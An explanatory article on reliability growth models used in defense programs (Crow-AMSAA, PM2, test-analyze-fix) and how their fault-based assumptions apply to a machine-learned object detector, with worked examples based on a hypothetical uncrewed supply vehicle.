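# Reliability growth models and fault-based failure assumptions applied to machine learning

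## How defense programs find and fix failures

Reliability growth is the improvement in a system's reliability that comes from correcting the causes of its failures during development. The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for program offices and contractors, defines reliability as the probability that an item does its job for a given length of time under specified conditions of use. Defense programs pursue reliability growth through test-analyze-fix, in which engineers run the system, trace each failure to its cause, change the design and run the system again. Statistical growth models, such as the Crow-AMSAA model, turn the record of test failures into a curve that managers can use to plan and track progress.

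The routine was developed for hardware, where a failure usually has a physical cause that someone can find and change. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a designer's instructions. The question is which parts of the routine still work when a learned component fails.

### A leaking seal, from test to retest

One hypothetical example, with invented numbers, is an uncrewed ground vehicle that hauls supplies along unpaved tracks. It has hydraulic brakes, which are ordinary hardware of the kind the routine suits best. It also has a camera and an object detector, a learned software component that finds people, vehicles and obstacles in the camera's images.

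The program drives its prototypes for 600 hours. One morning, at minus 25 degrees Celsius, a prototype rolls past the point where it is required to stop. This is a failure, an event in which the system does not meet its requirement. A failure happens at a specific time and place, and testers can count it before anybody knows the cause.

A tester records the event, along with the vehicle's number, its hours of running, the air temperature and what the vehicle was doing. The record goes into a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, which is often a database with a review board. *Defense Acquisitions* (2020), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of weapon reliability, lists such systems among the standard tools of reliability engineers. They keep failure data in one place, help a program rank its corrective actions and help engineers keep the same failure out of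 later designs. The entry for the brakes should stay open until a retest shows that the correction works.

Meanwhile, the mechanics find hydraulic fluid under a brake cylinder and replace the leaking seal with an identical one so that testing can continue. This is a repair, and the Department of Defense points out that repairs don't change a system's failure rate. The new seal will leak on the next cold morning for the same reason the old one did.

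Engineers look for that reason by putting a seal in a cold chamber. Below minus 20 degrees the rubber stiffens, stops pressing against the shaft and lets fluid past. The fault is the choice of rubber. A fault is a specific defect that causes failures and that someone can in principle locate and correct. This one is in the design, but others are in code, a single bad part or a manufacturing step. The failure mode is the mechanism by which the system fails, in this case leakage past a cold, stiff seal.

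Growth models assume that each failure mode has its own constant failure rate until someone corrects it, and much of the bookkeeping depends on this assumption. Suppose a vehicle fails 12 times in 600 hours of operation, and four of those failures come from cold seals. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is operating time divided by the number of failures, so the vehicle's MTBF is 50 hours, and cold seals account for a third of its failures.

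A fix, unlike a repair, changes the design, the manufacturing process, or the way people operate or maintain the system. In this example, the fix is a rubber that stays soft in the cold. Managers have to approve the change, and they may decline. Failure modes in off-the-shelf commercial equipment, or in parts carried over from older systems, often go uncorrected. In the handbook, a failure mode that management leaves alone is an A-mode, and one that gets a corrective action is a B-mode.

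Most programs cannot stop testing at every failure until a fix is ready, so they make some changes during a test phase and the rest in a corrective action period afterwards. A late fix gets less test time, so testers are less likely to discover that it does not work or that it introduced a new failure mode. The part installed in the test vehicles may also be a stopgap, in which case the production version needs its own test.

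Engineers then retest the vehicles in the cold. According to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study that the Pentagon requested from an expert panel, retesting serves both to verify that the failure mode has gone or become milder and to check that the change has introduced no new ones. Both checks are necessary because a corrective action rarely reduces a failure rate to zero, and a softer rubber may wear out sooner in the heat. Suppose the vehicles have nine failures in the next 600 hours, including one cold seal. The MTBF has risen from 50 hours to about 67, which is probably progress, though with so few failures luck could explain much of the change. Later rounds tend to bring smaller gains because the failure modes with the highest rates turn up first.

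All of these numbers depend on where and how the vehicle drives. Its operating profile is the mix of conditions and demands it meets in use, and how often it meets each. The handbook's version covers peacetime and wartime uses and gives the percentage of time a system spends in each type of environment and terrain. If the program had tested only in summer, the seal would not have failed, and the MTBF would have overstated the vehicle's reliability in cold countries.

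Measured reliability can fall even as a program removes failure modes. In an example from the National Research Council, a program tests a system in the cold, fixes the failure modes it finds, and then tests in the heat, where measured reliability is lower. This example could be used to argue for a separate growth curve for each environment. The panel thought that somewhat extreme, but maintained that reliability growth is specific to the conditions of use.

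### Why the Pentagon cares, and how often systems fall short

An unreliable system is less likely to complete its mission and may endanger the people who depend on it. It also spends more time under repair and uses more spare parts. GAO reports that when the Marine Corps took its MV-22 tiltrotor aircraft to Iraq, maintainers had to strip parts from some aircraft to keep others flying, which left fewer available for missions. Operating and support costs, which reliability strongly affects, make up about 70 percent of a weapon system's lifetime cost.

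Seven years into production of the F-22A fighter, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and help the aircraft reach its baseline reliability requirement. In 2009 Charles McQueary, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, argued that an extra 2.4 hours of mean time to failure on one model of Seahawk helicopter would have saved $592.3 million over 20 years, and that an extra 3.6 hours on another model would have saved $107.2 million. The National Research Council repeats both estimates, but McQueary was making the case for spending more on reliability. The estimates differ by a factor of more than five, so the payoff from an added hour depends heavily on the aircraft.

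Commercial manufacturers bear the costs of product failures through warranty claims and recalls. In defense, the government and military users bear most of the risk, because the government commits to large purchases before deficiencies are evident.

The best-known figures on how often defense systems fall short of their reliability requirements are now old. The National Research Council recorded that half of the 52 major systems on which the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011 failed to meet their reliability thresholds. The Pentagon cancelled none of them, and all went on to full-rate production. A separate DOT&E review in fiscal 2011 found that 9 of 15 systems had missed theirs. Among operational tests of the largest programs, 41 percent met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but only 20 percent did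 between 1996 and 2000. Of 170 systems under DOT&E's purview since 1985, a smaller share, 30 percent, had not demonstrated their required reliability. These counts cover different sets of systems and tests, so together they don't establish a trend.

DOT&E's recent annual summaries report how many systems are operationally suitable, a broader judgment that covers availability, ease of maintenance, safety and training as well as reliability. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 3 of 13 systems suitable, down sharply from 7 of 12 in the office's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024 and 9 of 16 in the one for fiscal 2023. But the sample is small and changes from year to year. The three years together give 19 of 41, or 46 percent, close to the 48 percent (77 of 159) that the office reports for fiscal 2016 to 2024.

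Reliability or availability shortfalls are among the reasons for poor ratings in all three years. Sometimes reliability is the main reason. FlightGlobal quoted the office's verdict that the Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band, a jamming system for the Navy's EA-18G aircraft, was unsuitable primarily because of "lingering reliability concerns." The new percentages are not directly comparable with the old ones because suitability covers much more than reliability, but they give little reason to think that the problem has gone away.

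The National Research Council traced poor reliability in operational tests to shortfalls already present in the earliest stages of developmental testing, so the test-analyze-fix cycle is not necessarily to blame for this record. It said the Pentagon had relied on long, expensive testing of whole systems to correct weak designs, whereas commercial firms put the effort into the initial design. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had concluded in 2008 that no amount of testing makes up for a badly formulated reliability program.

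GAO found much the same contrast in 2020. The four companies it studied looked for component problems early. The seven defense programs it reviewed often put schedule and cost first, though the three newest followed more of the commercial practices. The cycle has therefore had mixed results even with seals and gearboxes, and its performance on learned components should be judged against that history rather than an ideal.

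### When the failing part is the detector

The vehicle's detector takes in a camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first, the weights are typically random and the output is useless.

To train the network, engineers collect many thousands of images on which human annotators have drawn the correct boxes. A training program runs images through the network and measures how far the output is from the annotators' boxes. It then calculates, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this process over the whole collection many times. The engineers then freeze the weights and load the detector onto the vehicle.

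The engineers choose the images, the layout of the network and the measure of error. The training algorithm then calculates the weights, without anyone writing down a rule for what a person looks like.

Now suppose that at dusk the vehicle drives toward a soldier crouching on the track under a rain poncho. The detector outputs no bounding box, and the vehicle keeps going until a safety operator presses the stop button. The vehicle is required to stop for people in its path, so this is a failure just as the late braking was, and the early steps of the cycle work well enough here. Testers can record the time, light and weather, save the images, and run them through the detector again at base to reproduce the miss.

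Reproducing a failure is a large part of fixing ordinary software. The National Research Council describes software failure modes as deterministic in concept: a given piece of code, called on to support the same function, responds identically every time, and any randomness comes from when the calls arrive. A network with frozen weights behaves in much the same way, apart from small rounding differences between computers, but reproducing its failures is less help in finding the cause. In ordinary code, a programmer who can reproduce a failure can step through the instructions until they find the wrong one, such as a reversed comparison. Stepping through the network leads only to millions of multiplications that the computer carried out correctly, so there is no faulty instruction to find.

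Some of the possible causes are still ordinary faults. The lens may be muddy, or a bug may shrink the images too far before they reach the detector. Someone may have set the confidence threshold too high, or annotators may have missed crouching people when drawing boxes on a batch of training images. An investigator can find and correct any of these.

If all those checks find no problem, the engineers may suspect that the training images included hardly any crouching figures in ponchos at dusk. That would make the scene an unfamiliar input, meaning one unlike those used to train and test the component. This explanation is reasonable, and they can test it by gathering more such images, but it does not identify a defect in a specific place, like the one in the seal's rubber. Usually no single weight holds the mistake, and changing the weights that contributed to it would also change the detector's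 output on other images. Engineers may reasonably disagree over whether thin training data counts as a fault or whether the miss is a performance limitation, meaning that the system falls short even though every part works as built.

The other terms fit this case imperfectly, some worse than others. Repair hardly applies, because no part of the detector broke and a fresh copy would miss the same soldier. The obvious fix is to add images of crouching people and retrain, but retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the retest has to cover far more than people in ponchos at dusk.

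The failure mode is perhaps the hardest concept to carry over to machine learning. Engineers can define the cold-seal mode by temperature, but nobody can say in advance whether the missed soldier belongs with crouching people in daylight, with standing people in ponchos, or with anything low and dark at the edge of a track. Somebody still has to decide, because the grouping determines which later failures count as the same problem recurring, and so whether the program can tell that its fix worked.

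## Fitting a growth curve and knowing what it assumes

After months of testing and fixing a system, engineers need to know how reliable it is now. Dividing all the test hours by all the failures underestimates its current reliability if the system has improved, because the count includes failures that engineers have since corrected. Counting only the hours since the last fix avoids that problem, but those hours may contain two failures or none, which is too few for a good estimate. A growth model uses the whole record. An analyst assumes that failures become rarer according to a mathematical pattern, fits the pattern to the failure times and uses it to estimate the current failure rate. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the failures follow the assumed pattern.

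According to the National Research Council, two kinds of model cover most defense applications. The Crow-AMSAA model uses only the times of failures, not their causes. Mode-based models, such as PM2, add up the failure rates of separate failure modes and lower each rate when engineers fix that mode.

### Duane's straight line

In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared the development records of several kinds of aircraft equipment, including generators, jet engines and hydro-mechanical devices. For each one, he divided the failures so far by the test hours so far and plotted the result against the hours on logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line. Hall (2008) points out in the dissertation *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems* that many later models take that line as a basic assumption.

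A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. If C(t) is the cumulative failure rate after t hours of testing, Duane's line is

C(t) = λt^(−α)

where λ (lambda) sets the height of the line and α (alpha), the growth rate, sets how steeply it falls. In the Department of Defense's historical data, α averages 0.34 for systems that log their use in time or distance. At that rate, ten times as much testing brings the cumulative failure rate down to 46 percent of its earlier value. The next reduction of the same proportion takes ten times as much testing again.

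Duane thought an α of 0.5 would suit every system. The Department of Defense calls that unrealistic, since growth rates have ranged from 0.23 to 0.53 for time- and distance-based systems and from 0.27 to 0.64 for missiles. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model*, a page in an online engineering reference, adds that no underlying theory lets an engineer calculate the line's parameters before testing starts. Duane found the pattern in aircraft equipment, and it applies to other systems, including those with learned components, only as far as their own failure data support it.

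His line also does not account for chance. Two identical programs would fail at different times, and nobody could tell from the line alone whether an apparent improvement was luck.

### Crow's statistical version

Larry Crow supplied the missing statistics in 1974. The Crow-AMSAA model takes its name from him and from the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, the office that developed it. In this model the number of failures is random, and its expected value after T hours is

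N(T) = λT^β

where β (beta) equals 1 − α. The failure intensity, the expected number of failures per hour at that point in the test, is the slope of this curve:

λβT^(β−1)

If β is below 1, the failure intensity falls as testing goes on and the system becomes more reliable. If β is 1, the intensity is constant and there is no growth. If β is above 1, the intensity rises and the system becomes less reliable. The current MTBF is 1 divided by the current intensity. The model is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which means that the failure intensity can change over time and that the number of failures in one period does not affect the number in the next.

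The smooth curve approximates a failure rate that falls in steps. The rate is constant between design changes, and each successful fix lowers it. The approximation works well when engineers install many small fixes during a test phase. If they save the fixes for the end, the rate stays flat during the phase and then drops sharply, and a power law fits neither part. For this reason, *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a guide from the reliability software company ReliaSoft, limits the model to tracking reliability within one test phase.

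Estimating β takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a test ends at a time T fixed in advance, after N failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on. If several prototypes run at once, their hours are added together. The values that make the observed data most probable are

β = N / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

current MTBF = T / (Nβ)

where Σ means the sum over all the failures. The logarithm ln(T/tᵢ) is large for an early failure and close to zero for a late one. When failures crowd into the early hours, the sum is large and β is small.

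Suppose engineers install fixes during a 1,000-hour test of the uncrewed ground vehicle, and it fails at 4, 16, 40, 80, 130, 200, 310, 470, 660 and 900 hours. Dividing 1,000 by each failure time and taking natural logarithms gives 5.52, 4.14, 3.22, 2.53, 2.04, 1.61, 1.17, 0.76, 0.42 and 0.11, which add up to about 21.5. Then β is 10 divided by 21.5, or about 0.465, and the current MTBF is 1,000 divided by (10 × 0.465), or about 215 hours, compared with a plain average of 100 hours over the whole test.

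A rough check supports the higher figure. Eight of the failures came in the first 500 hours and two in the last 500, so the second half alone has an MTBF of 250 hours. The growth is also hard to explain by luck. If the failure rate had been constant, the ten logarithms would add up to about 10 on average, and their sum would reach 21.5 or more in only about one test in 500.

An approximation that Crow developed, and that the Department of Defense uses, puts the lower 80 percent confidence bound for the estimate of 215 hours at about 136 hours. More failures narrow the range, but slowly. In one of the handbook's examples, two prototypes have 45 failures in 300 hours, and the 90 percent interval for the estimated MTBF of 8.07 hours still runs from 5.7 to 11.9 hours.

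The estimate of β is biased in small samples, and the usual correction multiplies it by (N − 1)/N. Here, that would lower the estimate to 0.419 and raise the estimated current MTBF to 239 hours. Either the corrected or the uncorrected estimate is defensible, but switching between them from one report to the next will show growth or decline that did not happen.

Surprisingly, an extra failure in the first hour of this test would raise the formula's estimated MTBF from 215 hours to 235, because the improvement since then would look steeper. An extra failure at hour 990 would lower it to 178. A program therefore gains nothing by getting early failures removed from the record, and it can inflate its estimate by starting the test with prototypes known to be unreliable.

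Analysts can test whether the power law fits with the Cramér-von Mises statistic, which measures how far the failure times lie from those the fitted curve predicts. For this test it is about 0.016, well below 0.212, the critical value in ReliaSoft's table for rejecting the model with ten failures at the 5 percent level. The invented times are tidier than real ones would be. Even with real times, passing with only ten failures would be weak evidence, because many other smooth curves would also pass.

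### Adding up the failure modes

The Crow-AMSAA calculation would be the same whether the ten failures came from ten causes or one. Managers need to know the causes to decide which fixes to pay for, and mode-based models track them. In these models, the system's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its failure modes. A-modes, which management has chosen not to fix, keep their rates, as do B-modes that testers have not yet found. Fixing a B-mode reduces its rate by a fraction called the fix effectiveness factor.

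The vehicle's cold seals failed four times in the first 600 hours and once in the 600 hours after the rubber was changed, which would give a fix effectiveness of 0.75. Five failures are too few for a reliable estimate. Most values instead come from expert judgment or earlier programs, and the Department of Defense gives a historical average of 0.70, with a range from 0.55 to 0.85. According to a footnote, software fixes may be more effective. The figures date from 1990, so they don't show how effective retraining a neural network is.

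Management strategy (MS) is the share of the initial failure rate that comes from B-modes, not the share of failure modes that get fixed. A program that corrects 19 of its 20 failure modes can still have an MS far below 0.95 if the uncorrected mode is the most frequent.

These quantities set a ceiling on what testing and fixing can achieve. If testers eventually found every B-mode and engineers fixed each with the average effectiveness, the system would reach its growth potential:

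growth potential = initial MTBF / (1 − MS × average fix effectiveness)

The vehicle's initial MTBF of 50 hours means 20 failures per 1,000 hours. If the MS is 0.95, one of the 20 comes from A-modes and stays. The other 19 come from B-modes, and fixes with an average effectiveness of 0.8 reduce them to 3.8. The total is then 4.8 failures per 1,000 hours, an MTBF of about 208 hours. Further testing would not raise the MTBF above that unless managers decided to correct some A-modes or engineers found better fixes.

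The growth potential is very sensitive to fix effectiveness. At the historical average of 0.70, the vehicle's growth potential drops to 149 hours. Across the full historical range of 0.55 to 0.85, it varies from 105 to 260 hours. When a program's plan states a growth potential, a reviewer should therefore first ask where the fix effectiveness came from.

The growth potential also depends on MS, which a learned component can lower. If the object detector causes a fifth of the vehicle's failures and the engineers know of no dependable way to correct them, those failures count as A-mode failures for now. MS can then be no higher than 0.80, and the growth potential falls from 208 hours to 139, even if every mechanical fix works as well as before.

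The ceiling is also proportional to the initial MTBF, so a weak initial design limits how reliable the system can become. An older Pentagon standard assumed that about 30 percent of a system's reliability would come from design choices and the other 70 percent from growth during testing. The National Research Council noted that critics called this approach too reactive.

### The PM2 planning curve

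Growth potential is the reliability a program could reach if it tested forever. PM2 (Planning Model Based on Projection Methodology), which Paul Ellner and J. Brian Hall published in 2006, also shows how quickly the program might get there. Crow-AMSAA planning depends on a growth rate that managers can't set directly, while PM2 uses quantities they control or at least influence: the initial and goal MTBF, MS, average fix effectiveness, total test time, the dates of the corrective action periods, and the delay between finding a failure mode and installing its fix.

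The model's central assumption concerns discovery. Failure modes differ widely in how often they occur, and the frequent ones tend to show up first. If λB is the initial failure rate of all the B-modes together, the part that belongs to modes still undiscovered after t hours is

h(t) = λB / (1 + bt)

where b is a constant that sets the pace of discovery. If engineers had fixed every B-mode found so far, with average effectiveness d, the expected failure rate would be

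λA + (1 − d)(λB − h(t)) + h(t)

The first term is the failure rate of the A-modes, the second is the rate that remains from the B-modes after fixing, and the last is the rate of B-modes not yet seen. The reciprocal of the total is an MTBF that rises with test time toward the growth potential.

Planners draw that smooth curve and then put steps under it. The MTBF stays flat during each test phase and jumps after each corrective action period. In the example from the Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-189C, the MTBF starts at 25 hours and rises to 42, 73 and 90 hours after three successive periods. A failure mode must appear at least four months before a period begins for its fix to be ready in time, so fixes for modes found late in a phase are delayed until the following period.

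The planners worked backward to the 90-hour goal from the requirement of 65 hours. The system must demonstrate 65 hours with 80 percent confidence in its initial operational test, the formal trial before full-rate production. To have a reasonable chance of passing, it should have a true MTBF of about 81 hours in that test. Systems often do worse in operational tests than in developmental ones, so the planners allowed for a 10 percent drop and set the developmental goal at 90 hours.

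This example fails one of the handbook's checks. With an MS of 0.95 and a fix effectiveness of 0.8, an initial MTBF of 25 hours gives a growth potential of 104 hours. The 90-hour goal is 86 percent of that, although the handbook recommends 60 to 80 percent. By the model's equations, testers must find the failure modes that account for 95 percent of the initial B-mode failure rate to reach the goal, and under the model they find modes accounting for about two thirds of that rate in the first tenth of the test. A reviewer should be able to judge from experience with similar systems whether that is believable.

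PM2 and its relatives remain part of official practice. In 2011 the Army told its largest programs to plan with PM2, though it allowed exceptions, and DOT&E requires a growth curve in a program's test plan but doesn't specify how to draw it. Standards.ie's *MIL-HDBK-189 Revision C* (2011), a standards catalog entry, lists the handbook as current and records a 2016 validation notice. The Pentagon's latest general guidance on the subject, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Reliability and Maintainability (R&M) Engineering Management Body of Knowledge* (2025), still calls for a reliability growth curve in a program's engineering plan and for growth testing of systems and subsystems. Its section on artificial intelligence discusses AI as a tool for reliability engineers, for example to predict maintenance or analyze failure trends, but does not cover how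 to grow the reliability of a learned component.

### What each model assumes

Crow-AMSAA and PM2 differ in several assumptions that matter for a learned component. The two models often appear in the same test plan, and people tend to speak as if all growth models made the same assumptions.

| Assumption | Crow-AMSAA | PM2 |
|---|---|---|
| The system has separate failure modes, each with its own constant rate until someone fixes it | Not needed; the model uses only the times of all failures | Needed |
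| Fixes add no new failure modes | Not needed, although new modes can spoil the fit | Needed |
| Test conditions stay the same and match the operating profile | Needed | Needed |
| Test time is the only input | Yes | Only for discovery; planners also supply MS, fix effectiveness and the schedule of fixes |
| The failure rate stays constant once testing and fixing end | Needed if the final MTBF is to describe later use | Follows from the constant rate of each failure mode |

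The power law does not require a finite list of faults. Its expected number of failures never levels off. The curve fitted to the vehicle's test gives 10 failures at 1,000 hours, 29 at 10,000 and 85 at 100,000. The power law also does not require anyone to correct faults. ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis* recommends it for systems under minimal repair, in which mechanics do just enough to get a failed system running again. It can describe both a prototype that improves, with β below 1, and an old truck that breaks down more and more often, with β above 1.

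An analyst can fit Crow-AMSAA to a detector's misses without first determining whether faults caused them. But a good fit does not show that anyone removed a fault. If the test drivers stopped going out at dusk, the misses would become rarer, β would fall below 1, and the curve could still fit well.

Test-analyze-fix requires more than the power law does, because engineers can only correct a cause that they can find and change. PM2's equations have the same requirement. Testers must be able to recognize each failure mode when it recurs. Otherwise, as with the soldier in the poncho, they can't say whether the latest failure is new or a repeat, and the undiscovered failure rate h(t) has no clear meaning. PM2 does not need a known number of failure modes, and the Department of Defense suggests only that there should be at least five times as many potential B-modes as the program expects to find.

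The assumption that fixes add no new failure modes can be wrong even when the fix is to a seal. But a hardware fix usually changes only a small part of the system, and engineers can list what else it might affect, whereas they have no such list after retraining a model.

Growth models also treat every hour of testing as equivalent, and generally assume that nothing changes between tests except the corrections. The National Research Council's example of cold tests followed by hot ones breaks that assumption. The panel also noted that gentle laboratory tests inflate the early figures and make later field tests look like a decline, and that adding a new software module can lower measured reliability even though every earlier fix worked. As a partial remedy, Crow proposed in 2008 comparing the actual mix of uses with the planned mix at set points in the test and adjusting the remaining testing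 to match. This works if testers know which conditions matter. For brakes these might be temperature, load and slope, but nobody has a complete list for a detector.

The final step is to predict reliability in the field from the test results. ReliaSoft notes that if improvements stop when the test ends, failures continue under the model at the constant rate reached at that point. With an MTBF of 215 hours, the vehicle would have an 89 percent chance of finishing a 24-hour mission without a failure, compared with 79 percent at an MTBF of 100 hours. Both figures assume that the failure rate stays constant throughout the mission and is the same in service as in testing.

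All of this mathematics was developed for hardware. EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-189 Rev. A*, a catalog page for the 2009 edition of the handbook, quotes a warning that the edition was not meant to cover growth testing and planning for software, only to count software failures as they occurred in system tests. The National Research Council observed that hardware and software failures are usually counted together, although their underlying probabilities are quite different, and that the resulting curve may still fit the data. Much the same is true of a learned component. Its failures can be included in the total, and the fit may be acceptable, even if the reasoning behind the model does not apply to it.

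### What the 2015 panel accepted and refused

The National Research Council's panel, writing about ordinary defense systems rather than AI, criticized growth models mainly because test time is often a poor predictor of reliability and because the models generally leave out the circumstances of the test. It still thought the models were useful for some purposes, and it judged each purpose separately.

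The panel viewed planning as the best use of growth models. Before development starts, a program has to budget test hours with very little information, and the panel considered growth models a reasonable way to do it if the assumed values are plausible. It called DOT&E's requirement for a growth curve "eminently reasonable." It suggested taking β from systems with a similar structure that have already been tested. A program with a new kind of learned component may have no such systems to draw on, in which case its β is a guess and should be labeled as one in the plan.

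The panel also accepted using growth models to combine results from several tests into an estimate of current reliability, as long as analysts check the assumptions. It suspected that many don't, and that they often use the models only to fit a curve. In those cases, it doubted that the models would outperform ordinary regression, which assumes nothing about failure modes or fixes. Likewise, if the only aim is to describe how a detector's failures per hour have changed, a simple trend line works as well and needs fewer assumptions.

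The panel thought a planning curve could also be used to trigger a review when a program visibly departs from it, and the Department of Defense describes a way to set the threshold. In its example, a system should reach an MTBF of 70 hours after 1,875 hours of testing, with a growth rate of 0.25, which puts its MTBF at about 60 hours after 1,000 hours of testing. In a simulation of 2,500 programs that follow this plan exactly, a fifth have an estimated MTBF of about 46 hours or less at that point. A real program whose estimate falls to 46 hours gets a warning, but by construction, one in five programs that are on plan would get the same warning by chance. The panel also cautioned that staying on the curve doesn't prove a system is reliable, because the tests may have been easier than actual use.

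The panel was warier of projections that include expected gains from fixes nobody has tested yet. These projections depend on experts' estimates of how well the fixes will work, and they are too high if analysts ignore failure modes that testing has not revealed. The panel said that when a system is well short of its requirement, such a projection has limited credibility as evidence of compliance.

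It did not support long-range prediction without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show the models failing beyond "the very near future." The length of the extrapolation matters a great deal. In a ReliaSoft example with 82 failures in 2,909 hours, the model predicts about two more by hour 3,000, extending the record by 3 percent. Extending the vehicle's curve from 1,000 hours to 10,000 would predict an MTBF of 737 hours, based on ten failures and the assumption that engineers will keep finding and fixing problems at the same pace for nine times as long as they have so far.

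## Deciding what counts as a failure and whether it has a fault behind it

Before an analyst can fit a growth curve, someone has to decide which events in the test log were failures. For mode-based models such as PM2, someone also has to decide what caused each failure and whether a fix could remove the cause. Both decisions are usually easy when a seal leaks, but neither is easy when a detector misses a soldier.

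How to count misses is not obvious, because a detector that processes ten images a second has ten chances a second to find a person and will often miss in one image and succeed in the next. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that a single miss may do no harm, because the vehicle can make up for it by braking harder a moment later, but a miss that lasts for most of the approach leaves no room to stop. They therefore describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time during an approach that the detector misses the obstacle.

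The supply vehicle has to stop for people in its path, so its testers should count at most one failure per approach, however many images the detector got wrong. If the detector misses a person in 30 images over three seconds and the operator has to press the stop button, that counts as one failure. Misses in single images are still worth logging as an early warning. But if the testers switch from one count to the other partway through a test, the growth curve will jump even if the vehicle's reliability hasn't changed.

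### A broken part, a bug and a miss

Suppose the vehicle fails to stop for a person on three different days. On Monday, the camera's image is black because vibration has cracked a solder joint in the camera. The camera worked the week before, and an engineer can find the crack under a microscope.

The camera works, but the software that adjusts brightness has a bug. At one exposure setting, its numbers overflow and bright areas turn black. The code has been wrong since a programmer wrote it, so nothing has broken. It fails every time that setting comes up, and an engineer can find the faulty line by comparing the code with what it was supposed to do.

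A detector can miss a soldier crouching in a poncho at dusk even when the camera and the code both work as designed. The miss repeats on every replay, but the engineer cannot attribute it to any line of code.

Repeatability is a poor test of whether a failure comes from a bug. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues observe in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used set of definitions from 2004, that most of the faults left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. A frozen detector's misses are often easier to reproduce than those bugs. Tuesday's bug is different because the engineer can check the code against a written intention. Wednesday's miss looks like a performance limitation until somebody finds a defect behind it.

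### How two road-vehicle standards divide the cases

Carmakers have separate standards for malfunctions and limitations. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarizes a hazard under that standard as a potential source of harm that comes from malfunctioning behavior, meaning behavior that departs from the design intent. Koopman and Widen see an implicit assumption that a system which carries out its design intent perfectly will be safe. The cracked joint and the overflow both fit the definition. The missed soldier fits badly because each part did what its design called for, even though the designers certainly intended the vehicle to stop.

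According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a companion standard to ISO 26262 became clear while ISO 26262 was under revision from 2016 to 2018. A first version appeared in January 2019, and the full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022 under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an object detector that misclassifies objects.

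The scope statement in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies and excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. A functional insufficiency can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning incomplete or wrong requirements, or a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit on what the technology can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the limited range of a front radar as an example of a performance insufficiency. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a detection range poorly chosen for the intended roads as an example of an insufficiency of specification, which a driver may be unable to distinguish from a performance insufficiency.

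A functional insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In the soldier example, the insufficiency is the detector's low success rate with people who don't look like those in its training images, and the triggering condition is the combination of a crouching figure, a poncho and dusk. The detector outputs no box for the soldier, the vehicle doesn't brake, and harm follows if the soldier stays on the track and nobody intervenes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima warn that not everything in the scene belongs to the triggering condition. An obstacle's color, for instance, may or may not be responsible for a particular miss. Engineers need experiments to learn which parts of the scene mattered.

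The remedies also differ. Under ISO 26262, engineers try to prevent or contain malfunctions. The newer standard's measures include modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing authority to someone else and addressing foreseeable misuse. Some of these leave the detector unchanged. Engineers following this approach accept that limitations will remain and try to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including undiscovered ones.

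The standard covers road vehicles in series production, so the supply vehicle's program would be borrowing its vocabulary rather than complying with it. The wording may also change, since ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

Some evidence suggests that limitations outnumber faults in automated driving. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 disengagements (cases where a test vehicle left automated mode) that companies reported to California for 2021. It attributes about five times as many to insufficiencies as to system faults. The ratio is rough because companies describe disengagements in very different detail, and the paper counts a fault only where a report clearly claimed one, so it probably misclassifies some faults. But even at half that ratio, a program that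 tracked only faults would miss most of what went wrong.

The team also watched about ten hours of road-test video and found 71 scenarios in which the driving system made an error, such as missing an object or making a bad prediction. They judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or another hazard if the driver had not stepped in or other people had behaved differently. They saw no sign of an internal fault in any of the videos, but they could not have seen a fault that raised no warning.

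### Sorting one missed detection

In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) distinguish problems that engineers can fix outright from trade-offs and from problems that users must put up with. Their example is a Doppler radar, which finds targets by their motion. If it misses fast-moving targets, the implementation has a fault that engineers should be able to fix. Lowering the detection threshold catches more slow-moving targets but also produces more false alarms from things moving in the wind. A stationary target may look just like its background, and there may be no design that can find it within the limits on size, weight and power.

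They warn that for many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy. The supply vehicle's engineers therefore have to investigate why it missed the soldier without knowing whether the problem is an easy one.

The engineers should first check that the detector missed the soldier, because a later stage may have discarded a correct detection. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that detected the back half of an articulated bus but still hit it, because its tracking system had ignored that half in favor of the front. To rule out this kind of error, they need a recording of the raw images, the detector's output and the vehicle's resulting model of its surroundings.

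Next they replay the raw images through the image-processing code that the team used in training. If the box now appears, the code on the vehicle is doing something different, and they have probably found a preprocessing bug. If the box appears even with the vehicle's own code, they should suspect timing or computing load. Fu and colleagues found in their simulations that an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, along with the objects in it. A replay on an idle computer would not reproduce this failure.

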